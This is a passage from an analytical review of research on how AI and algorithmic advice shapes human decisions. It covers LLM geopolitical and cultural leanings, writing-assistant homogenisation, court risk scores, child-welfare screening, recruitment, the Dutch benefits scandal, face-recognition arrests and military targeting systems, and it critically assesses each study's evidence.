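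Newer models' ratings of a policy also depend on who supports it. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared four models' ratings of identical economic and security policies, changing only the government that endorsed them. Ratings from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were substantially lower when the endorsement came from China or Russia instead of the United States or the European Union. DeepSeek was the main exception. The models' explanations often described Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of risk. Some of that suspicion may be reasonable, since the endorser can be a clue to a policy's purpose, but the models' answers would do little to challenge an analyst who shares it.

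A model that distrusts Chinese endorsements may still disagree with American policy. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' positions on United Nations resolutions with countries' voting records. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the United States had the voting record furthest from the positions of both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. The models may simply favour the humanitarian and cooperative language of the resolutions.

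In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) used real Security Council votes to try to define an unbiased answer. They tested GPT-4o-mini and three other small, older models, and reported that the models generally leaned towards the United States, Britain and France and against China and Russia. In one test, the models had to guess which country had vetoed a resolution that had actually passed. Three models named Russia most often, while GPT-4o-mini most often named the United States.

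Choi and colleagues count any such pattern as bias because nobody had vetoed these resolutions. But a model forced to say who cast a veto might sensibly choose a country with a record of opposition. The researchers' voting test is stronger because it compares each model's prediction with the country's actual vote. All four models predicted more support from the three Western members than those countries gave. For China, GPT-4o-mini predicted too much opposition and the other three models predicted too much support.

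Buying a model from another country may not remove these leanings. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests to shift power from one country to another. Their refusals depended on which countries were involved, and American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction. By contrast, *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) found that models from six of seven developers shifted towards their developer's country or region during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

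The two findings are compatible, because a model can move towards its home country and still have much the same leanings as its rivals. The language of the prompt matters as well. Bladon and Bent found that the model from the French company Mistral favoured France only when they prompted it in French, so a ministry that tested it only in English would have missed the bias.

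## Studies of how a model's cultural assumptions affect its users

A model's cultural leanings can harm its users in two ways. If the model's culture differs from the user's, its norms may displace the user's own. For example, an Indian manager who drafts a staff appraisal with an American-leaning assistant might praise initiative over loyalty without deciding to. If the two cultures match, the user may not notice an assumption that they share with the model. The best evidence is on displacement, and it comes from experiments on writing, not on decisions.

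### Indian writers and American suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, while the others could accept suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. Although the researchers did not ask for American suggestions, the first food GPT-4o offered Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

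The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (0.44 standard deviations) on a scale where 1 means identical. Texts also became more alike within each country, as expected when many people take phrases from the same source. The researchers compared assisted writers in one country with unassisted writers in the other to measure how far each group had moved towards the other. The suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. An American bias in the model would explain the difference, but Indians also took more of their text from the AI (53 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for Americans), so they might have moved further even with a neutral model.

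Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess each writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 91 per cent on unassisted texts to 84 per cent on assisted ones. On the leave emails alone, it fell from 83 to 60 per cent, and always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55 per cent. These emails didn't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, so the AI must have changed the style as well as the subject matter.

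The choice of what to write about was the closest the experiment came to studying decisions, and the evidence that suggestions affected it is weak. No unassisted Indian writer chose sushi as a favourite food, but three of the 36 with suggestions did. If the suggestions had no effect, all three would still have been in the assisted group about one time in five. Christmas was the favourite festival of 12.5 per cent of the unassisted Indians and 13.9 per cent of the assisted ones. People mostly kept their own preferences, but the software influenced how they described them. For example, unassisted essays on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while assisted ones tended towards family gatherings and gifts.

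### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether complete AI drafts displace both direct and indirect cultural styles of writing. They analysed emails from 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees, who wrote to an imagined supervisor in their own language. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The emails asked for a favour, disagreed with a decision or refused a task.

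The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and other signs of indirectness per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of them than American participants did when writing alone. The table shows how the count changed when participants had a draft.

| Change in markers of indirectness per 100 words | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
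| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that people kept nearly all of whatever they received. On average, between 87 and 95 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Someone who submits a draft almost unchanged will necessarily move further from their usual style if the draft was further from it to begin with. The researchers' statistical model fits this explanation. For every extra marker in a person's unassisted email, the assisted email had only about 0.07 more, so the writer's own style had almost disappeared. (A single email measures someone's style only roughly, which would also weaken the link.)

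The drafts were more extreme than most users would see, because the researchers chose the pairs that differed most in style. When they prompted three leading models in Japanese, the drafts contained 10.5 markers of indirectness per 100 words, compared with 7.8 when they prompted in English. A Japanese employee who prompts in Japanese would therefore usually get a draft that suited them better than the direct one in the experiment. The analysis also excluded anyone who had not requested both drafts, which was 36 per cent of the Americans but 3 per cent of the Japanese. Some of the Americans who requested neither said they preferred to use their own words.

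These results are far from showing that an assistant biases decisions. An official who accepts its wording for a refusal letter may have decided to refuse before opening it. But Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated model moved people's views towards the model's. A cultural lean is usually less explicit than an opinion, so it might affect judgement less, or it might be harder to notice and resist.

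### Whether shared values increase reliance

If people rely more on a system that shares their values, they will check it least where they are most likely to share its mistakes. The email experiment offers slight evidence that people do rely more on such a system. Draft text made up 90 per cent of Japanese participants' emails when the draft matched Japanese style and 87 per cent when it didn't. The match made no detectable difference for Americans.

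In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 149 Indian and American participants how an AI had answered questions about family, religion, trust and security. Participants whose own answers differed more from the AI's used less of its text. However, the analysis did not adjust for country, and Indians used about two and a half times as much AI text as Americans.

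That gap between countries is hard to explain if reliance simply rises with shared values. Indian participants also used more AI text than Americans in the earlier autocomplete experiment, although the suggestions suited them less. Writing in a second language or having a more favourable attitude to AI may affect reliance more than cultural fit does.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement about values from agreement about what to do. The 121 British and American participants completed a questionnaire about their personal values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows care, another recommended it because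 keeping a commitment is good for one's reputation, and the third recommended staying at home because a caring friend shouldn't take on too much.

Participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40 per cent of cases they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite choice, in 31 per cent the one that matched them on both values and choice, and in 29 per cent the one that matched only on the choice. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative if it appeals to their own values.

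The figures also fit a much less encouraging explanation. The researchers inferred each participant's preferred choice from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. If participants simply picked an adviser who recommended what they already wanted to do, and the inference was wrong for 40 per cent of them, those 40 per cent would all pick the only adviser who agreed with them. The other 60 per cent would have two advisers who agreed with them and might split evenly between the two. The result would be 40, 30 and 30 per cent, almost exactly what Park and colleagues found.

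An error rate that high is plausible. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used the same questionnaire in four Asian countries and compared the answers with the values people put first in concrete situations. The questionnaire ranked pairs of values correctly only about 53 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Park and colleagues could test the two explanations by first asking participants what they would do, then showing them the advice.

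Shared values also did not make participants willing to hand over control. When considering new tasks, they rejected all the advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult and 38 per cent of choices about whom to let act for them. Those who still chose an adviser to act for them no longer preferred one that shared their values but gave a different recommendation.

Research on shared errors, as opposed to shared values, is just as mixed. In the experiments in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), people found decision aids more predictable, accurate and useful when the aids made human-like mistakes. But in a small experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants trusted an adviser with their own bias less than one with the opposite bias. They placed more trust in the adviser who could tell them more that they didn't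 already know. This is sensible, but the participants dealt with each adviser repeatedly. A manager who hires two people a year has little chance to learn where an assistant's errors coincide with their own.

### What people say they want

Yao and colleagues also surveyed people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore on whether language models should fit their users' cultural values. More than 80 per cent of respondents considered this at least "somewhat necessary". Most expected to be more willing to use models for value-laden questions if the fit were better, and some gave mismatched values as a reason for avoiding them.

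The survey is reasonable evidence that many people notice or expect a mismatch and would like developers to reduce it. It doesn't show that a better fit would improve anyone's decisions, or even that people would use such a model more. "Somewhat necessary" is an easy answer to give, and the pooled results don't show any differences between the four countries. Yao and colleagues list the questions together with their screening form for a paid study of cultural values, so the respondents may already have been interested in the subject.

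"Cultural alignment" can also mean different things to different respondents. A parent in Seoul may want information from a model about what Korean grandparents usually expect without wanting advice that favours the grandparents. The 80 per cent could include people who want local knowledge, agreement or both.

### A modest applicant

An adviser who ignores local customs can be useless as well as disrespectful, for instance by recommending that someone openly challenge a superior in an office where that would end their career. But fitting the system to its users may remove the only challenge to a local assumption. To see the conflict, suppose a manager works in a country where job applicants usually promote themselves. A foreign engineer, asked about a successful project, credits the team. The manager notes "lacks leadership" and asks an AI assistant to check the assessment.

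An assistant fitted to the manager's culture will probably agree with the manager's assessment of the engineer. It will also express the assessment in terms that colleagues recognise, and it may correctly predict how local clients would react to the engineer. But the assumption that good leaders always claim credit will go unquestioned, and the manager may take the agreement as independent support.

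An assistant with the applicant's norms would be more likely to treat the answer as good manners. That would challenge the manager's judgment, but it could also be wrong. Suppose 20 foreign applicants answer this way, and 12 of them did lead their projects. A manager who marks down all 20 is wrong about 12, and an assistant that shares the manager's assumption corrects none of those mistakes. If the assistant instead always excuses modesty, a manager who follows it is wrong about the other eight. Neither assistant can distinguish the applicants who led from those who didn't, but the manager could do so by asking which decisions each applicant made personally, or by calling a former employer.

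Leaving a model with its American default does not solve the problem either. If a manager from a country that prizes modesty found an American applicant boastful, the model might usefully object. But if a self-promoting manager misjudged a modest engineer, the same default would reinforce the mistake.

Developers can resolve part of the conflict by separating knowledge of a culture from agreement with it. The assistant could follow local employment law and local manners in its wording, and still point out that people from elsewhere may describe their achievements differently. A disagreement about values would remain. If the job involves selling to local clients, self-promotion may be a relevant skill, and knowing the culture doesn't determine how much weight that skill deserves.

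Fitting a model to a culture could also make its answers more conventional than its users' own views. Yao and colleagues compared models' imitations of the four Asian cultures with participants' own values and with the values they believed their community held. The imitations were nearly always closer to the perceived community values. They also resembled adults under 45 more than older ones. An assistant with this tendency could present an expectation of leaders to the manager as shared by everyone, even if many of the manager's colleagues privately disagree with it.

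### Several answers with their assumptions named

One proposal is for the assistant to offer several assessments and state the value assumption behind each. For the engineer, it could give a low leadership score based on the assumption that claiming credit is part of the job, and a higher one based on the project's results and the assumption that modesty is courtesy. It could then suggest asking the question about personal decisions, since the answer might make it unnecessary to choose between the scores.

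Naming the assumptions behind a recommendation can reveal differences between people who agree on the recommendation itself. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a participant from Singapore and another from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation. One cared mainly about accuracy and the other about public order, so they might well disagree about a true report that caused panic.

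It is less clear that models can produce such a list well. In Rahman and Salam's test, some of the answers meant to represent different cultures were so similar that the researchers had to generate them again. The models' explanations of their choices often mentioned group loyalty or achievement, but only about 5 per cent mentioned assertiveness and 6 per cent gender equality. The manager and the engineer's culture disagree about assertiveness, so a list of assumptions could easily omit the important one.

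Even a good list allows selective adherence, because a manager who thinks poorly of foreign applicants can choose the low score every time and cite the principle beside it.

Gao and colleagues tested one part of the proposal, telling users about an AI's values. Participants who saw only a chart of the AI's answers to questions about values before writing took 24 per cent of their text from the AI, compared with 36 per cent for those who saw no chart. In two other versions, participants answered the same questions themselves before seeing the AI's answers, either alone or next to their own. Neither version reduced reliance significantly, and essays in both groups were more alike than those of people who had seen no chart. Most of the AI's suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so the chart probably worked as a general warning rather than as a guide to particular assumptions.

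Park and colleagues tested another part by showing people recommendations based on different values side by side, but they did not label the values or measure what anyone decided. Neither experiment can show whether a manager would judge the engineer more fairly with several labelled assessments. To find out, researchers could show managers recorded interviews with people whose past performance is known and ask for a first rating. They could then randomly assign each manager a culturally fitted recommendation, a set of labelled alternatives or no advice. They would check whether the alternatives raised the ratings of modest applicants who had led their projects without also raising the ratings of applicants who hadn't.

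## Records and investigations of systems in use

A judge who sees risk scores every day for years may use them differently from a volunteer in an experiment who sees ten in one sitting. Court files, agency databases and official inquiries can show how people behave under pressures that experiments leave out, such as elections and the fear of blame. But these sources rarely include the user's opinion before the advice. Staff also often choose which cases to use a system for, so a difference between cases with and without advice may have nothing to do with the advice.

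### Judges who override risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Its judges usually decide during a phone call of a few minutes, in which a court employee describes the case and gives the risk level as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not demand money from defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2024) studied the effects of this law in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

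The recommendation covered about 90 per cent of cases, but judges could override it by saying a few words, as Albright's slides explain, and they often did. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the share of defendants released would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it actually rose by 4 points.

The recommendation made judges demand money less often, even though it should have given them little new information, since they already had access to the risk levels before the law. In the 2025 version, Albright estimates that decisions not to demand money rose by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. Albright attributes the change to the protection from blame that the recommendation gave judges. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point to the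 legislature. This resembles the "moral buffer" that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe, except that here it made decisions more lenient.

The recommendation benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Before the law, judges spared about 31 per cent of white defendants and 30 per cent of Black defendants from money bail. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference remained when Albright compared people with identical risk scores.

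Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky found that a risk recommendation affected judges' decisions differently for Black and white defendants. Much of this difference arose because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. When Albright allowed for differences between judges, the racial difference shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Without that adjustment, the results look like selective adherence by individual judges, which is how Megan Stevenson described them to The Intercept (2020) when she said that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones.

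In an invented example, the recommendation is to release defendants without money bail. In one county, it applies to 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and the judge follows it for half of each group. In another, it applies to 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and the judge follows it for 30 per cent of each. Across both counties, 48 per cent of the white defendants avoid money bail, compared with 40 per cent of the Black defendants, although neither judge treats the two groups differently. Comparing the counties would reveal the source of this gap, which checking each judge's overrides for racial differences would miss.

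Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed recommendations to keep these offenders out of prison less than half the time. Still, offenders just inside the low-risk category were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those just outside it. But judges also sentenced people with high scores more harshly, so the total number of nonviolent offenders they locked up didn't fall.

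Many of the overrides protected young people. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. The scores increased young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and full compliance would have increased it by 15 points. In the 2024 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. An override that looks like a prediction error may reflect a different view of the purpose of a sentence.

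Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that risk scores widened racial gaps in sentencing across Virginia, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in the gap in sentence lengths. In the courts that responded most to the scores, the gaps did grow, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Yi-Jen Ho's study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions, described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, found that judges more often rejected a recommended alternative to jail when the offender was Black.

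Both findings can be true because they come from different comparisons. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentencing with and without risk scores, while Ho compared Black and white offenders who had received the same recommendation. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before they had the scores. If a racial gap in how judges follow recommendations replaced an earlier gap of the same size, the software would have preserved a bias without increasing it.

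Ho also found that about 14 per cent of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommended alternative to jail, compared with 26 per cent when the judge chose jail instead. Tulane University presents this as evidence that following the software reduces crime. But judges know things that the score leaves out, and they may have jailed the people who were more dangerous. Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration in Virginia reduced reoffending, which makes it less likely that jail caused the higher rate. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how the jailed offenders would have behaved on probation, which court files cannot show.

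### Child-protection staff who corrected a tool

When someone phones to report that a child may be at risk, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate. A screening tool gives them a risk score based on public records. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of these decisions with those the scores alone would have produced. Under the scores alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The main result held when the researchers repeated the analysis with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

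*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes workers as reducing the tool's bias by overriding its errors. That is good evidence that the workers were a useful check on the tool. It doesn't show that the tool made decisions fairer than before, since the county never based decisions on the scores alone. To test that, researchers need to compare workers who have a score with workers who don't.

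*Better Together?* (2025) made this comparison in a randomised trial at a child-protection agency. Access to the score reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores, and may have removed it, though the estimates are imprecise. A low score for a particular child may have given workers something to rely on other than a stereotype. The workers told the researchers that they wanted to treat families more equally, so the score might have less effect in an office where staff don't share that aim.

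For a time, a technical fault in Allegheny County made the tool show wrong scores for some children, which let researchers study real errors instead of planted ones. Workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues. They also found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool differed by race in a way that would have added to past injustices.

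The workers could check a score against the caller's account and the family's records. This fits the experiments in which users caught errors more often when the advice was easy to check. It may also help explain why the workers did better than Kentucky's judges, who had only a few minutes on the phone. But the judges also had to worry about re-election, and the records of the two systems can't show which difference mattered more.

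### A recruitment platform in Denmark

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has offered them a list of 100 candidates for each job before they start searching. They can use the list or skip it. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. (Kaya works for Jobindex.)

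They measured fairness as the selection rate for women in the database divided by the rate for men. If recruiters contacted eight in every 1,000 women and ten in every 1,000 men, the ratio would be 0.8.

| How candidates reached the list | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list, all candidates contacted | 0.854 |
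| – candidates they took from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The best evidence that the recruiters corrected the system comes from jobs where they looked at its recommendations. For those jobs, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, but the candidates recruiters chose from its list had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters had 100 candidates to choose from and could search for more, unlike the participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, who mostly followed biased advice.

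Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and AI together were fairer than recruiters alone. This is less certain, because recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the job. The AI's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for jobs where they skipped it. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter had chosen a candidate. That could account for most of the difference of 0.041 between recruiters with and without the AI. (The paper gives this difference as 0.063, which is the figure for candidates found by searching afterwards.)

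A ratio below one doesn't prove discrimination either. The calculation compares the selected candidates with everyone in the database, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if every choice was fair. But the mix of vacancies can't be the whole explanation, because women were also under-represented in 74 of the 87 job categories when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within each category. In childcare, where women had 64 per cent of the CVs, the ratio was 0.73.

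It is unclear how the recruiters produced more balanced lists. Kaya and Bogers suggest the recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. But Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from the search results, so recruiters would have had to guess a candidate's gender from the rest of the CV. They may instead have judged suitability differently from the AI. Kaya and Bogers think the AI may have learned from decisions recruiters made when names and photos were still visible.

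### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many families. The official findings attribute the scandal to more than the discriminatory algorithm that people often blame for it.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for officials to check. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of Dutch citizenship as an indicator was discriminatory. Two parents whose applications differed only in citizenship could therefore face different chances of an investigation. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation for the scores. They therefore couldn't tell whether a high score was due to a suspicious invoice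 or the applicant's citizenship.

The consequences of a check for parents depended on the tax authority's strict interpretation of the law, not on the model. A missing document or small unpaid contribution could cost a family its entire allowance for the year. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the government, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

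Officials also acted on their own suspicions. In one investigation, they suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to families who used it before establishing that those families had done anything wrong. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised their treatment of 232 families. The Data Protection Authority found that officials had used applicants' nationality when looking for organised fraud, which was discriminatory whether or not the model was involved.

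The model therefore reflected an assumption about nationality that the officials also held, so a high score could have seemed to confirm their existing suspicions. The findings don't establish how often this happened, because nobody recorded what officials thought of an application before they saw its score. Leaving nationality out of the model would have removed one source of discrimination, but the families at the childminding agency would still have lost their payments.

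### Arrests after wrong face matches

Police use face-recognition software to compare an image of a suspect with photos of known people. Detectives are supposed to treat a match as a lead and check it. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched a blurry security image to his old driving licence photo. They had also shown a set of photos to a security contractor who hadn't witnessed the theft and had seen only the security video. She picked out Williams, which seemed to confirm the match, but both identifications were based on the same poor image.

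Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. According to her lawsuit, the woman in the security video was not visibly pregnant. In a 2025 investigation, The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face matches, and found that police had skipped basic checks, such as looking into alibis, or ignored evidence that contradicted the software.

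These arrests are good examples of automation bias, since officers acted on a match when they could have found or had already seen contrary evidence. It is harder to show that the software reinforced racial prejudice. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, and officers may have believed the matches more readily for that reason. But in government tests in 2019, many face-recognition systems produced more false matches for Black people than for white people. That could cause more wrongful arrests of Black people even if officers trusted every match equally. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need records of how often officers rejected matches for suspects of each race.

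Organisations can ignore contrary evidence for much longer than a single detective can. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how faulty accounting software led the UK Post Office to prosecute 736 people who ran local branches. Post Office managers accepted the software's figures instead of asking whether hundreds of branch operators were likely to be thieves. The software involved no AI, and one researcher quoted in the report blames "the gross failure of management". Misplaced trust in the software was only part of the failure, because the Post Office also had the power to prosecute people who disputed the figures.

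### Trusting Patriot and overruling AEGIS

The same CSET report compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles, help identify them and guide missiles towards threats. They can also fire without a human command if their operators allow it.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft after misidentifying them, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a target that it had wrongly identified. Army guidance made automatic operation the default, and critics said that training relied on "rote drills" instead of judgement. Kahn and colleagues argue that this, along with Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, taught operators to react quickly and trust the system.

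In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them, apparently because their expectations outweighed what was on their screens. They were already fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the previous year.

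The Vincennes incident is a clearer case of confirmation bias than most experiments on the subject. The system's reading contradicted the crew's belief, and they went beyond giving it too little weight and reported something different. Better software could not have corrected the error, because the reading was already right. A general instruction to be sceptical of automation could have made things worse.

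Kahn and colleagues use the two cases to argue that organisations can push people towards or away from trusting machines. The Army favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy wanted its crews to make their own. Their argument is plausible, but a few incidents, 15 years apart and in different wars, can't show how much the policies mattered. Some of the evidence for the Navy's approach also comes from a training manual published in 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, so the crew can't have learned from it. The report also compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits. It finds different risks in each but doesn't establish which design is safer.

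### Lavender and Maven

Israel has used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters. Another system, Gospel, also recommends targets. Kahn and colleagues treat these points as established in the West Point paper, but how carefully officers checked Lavender's output is in dispute.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that the magazine said used AI to identify suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male, even though they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database that analysts used to compare intelligence sources.

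Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by The Washington Post, say that the account of decisions made within seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Officers who approve a target without properly checking it may be showing automation bias, and more time or better training might help. But if their commanders have knowingly accepted a certain error rate, officers can follow the rules exactly and still kill the wrong people. Both problems could have occurred together. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of how long officers spent on each target, what else they looked at and how often they rejected a recommendation.

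The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from different sources and uses AI to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 one Army unit used the system to match the performance of a targeting operation from the 2003 Iraq war, using about 20 people where the earlier operation had used more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used it extensively. Information that had taken hours or days to reach them arrived in minutes, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

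These reports describe speed and scale, but they don't establish whether officers checked Maven's output less carefully than they would have checked a human analyst's, or whether the system contributed to particular mistakes. Faster software can give officers more time to examine each target, but only if commanders don't use it to increase the number of targets. An officer who reviews 16 targets in an eight-hour shift has 30 minutes for each one, but only three minutes if the number rises to 160. To assess the risk in either war, investigators would need to know how many targets each person had to review, as well as how accurate the system was.

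### Biased military advice and the law of war

An officer who carefully reviews a system's advice may still miss its bias if they share the assumptions built into it. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examines when acting on such biased advice would be illegal. It defines bias as an unintended and unfair tendency to treat some groups of people differently.

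A system can endanger civilians by mistaking them for fighters. If its training data associates groups of armed young men with enemy activity, it may flag men who are hunting or firing guns at a celebration. It can also miss civilians entirely. A system that estimates an area's population from phone signals, for example, will undercount people without phones. War can also make old data misleading. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of a population with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to 30 per cent during a conflict.

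The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets. It also bans attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and requires them to take all feasible precautions. A biased system could contribute to violations of all these rules, but a decision support system causes harm only if someone acts on its advice. SIPRI argues that a person who acts on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias or taking further steps to verify the target breaches the duty to take precautions. The harm doesn't have to be intentional, and negligence may be enough.

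On this view, formal human approval is not a legal defence if the person approving a strike doesn't really check it. But whether an attack was proportionate depends on the harm that commanders could reasonably have expected. Disputes may therefore be about whether they should have known of the bias, which depends partly on how well anyone had tested the system for the population concerned.

SIPRI also warns that a system which learns from its users can adopt their preferences. If an analyst keeps approving targets because of how young men move around a village, the software may learn to recommend more people like them.

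The law's ban on discrimination, known as the prohibition of adverse distinction, clearly protects prisoners and others in a warring party's power, but states and legal experts have not settled whether it also applies to choosing targets. If it does, a system that repeatedly overlooked a minority when estimating civilian harm could be unlawful for that reason as well.

SIPRI based its analysis on existing research, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. The analysis therefore explains how biased systems could lead to violations but can't show how often they have.

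### The cases that nobody investigates

Inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong. The American road safety regulator examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. Kahn and colleagues report that in at least 13 fatal crashes, drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways. In a separate case in 2016, a driver who died had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. These cases show that overreliance can kill, but researchers would also need data on journeys that ended safely to find out how often it does.

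Suppose investigators study 20 wrongful fraud accusations and find that the benefits officers followed the software in 18 of them. If officers follow the software in 90 per cent of all cases, 18 out of 20 is the expected number even if following it made wrongful accusations no more likely. Investigators therefore need to examine ordinary decisions as well before they can treat the number as strong evidence of automation bias.

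Successful checks by human reviewers often go unrecorded. When an officer notices that a high score is wrong and pays the claim, the payment may be the only record. If investigators see only the errors that officers missed, they will underestimate how useful human review is. The Allegheny researchers could count corrections because the county stored scores and decisions for all kinds of cases, including those where nothing went wrong.

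Other failures stay hidden because nobody can complain about them. A woman whom a recruiter never contacts doesn't know that the AI ranked her too low, and a parent may repay an allowance without realising that the accusation was false. Governments could not ignore the loss of the aircraft in the Patriot and Vincennes disasters, but when a system misidentifies a civilian on the ground as a fighter, the only official record of the death may list that person as an enemy.

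## Tests of changes to the interface

An office can change what its officers see on the screen, and when they see it, without retraining the software or replacing anyone. Most tests of such changes measure over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that users follow. This share is easy to lower, because users who ignore the software never follow its wrong advice.

### Why over-reliance is a poor score

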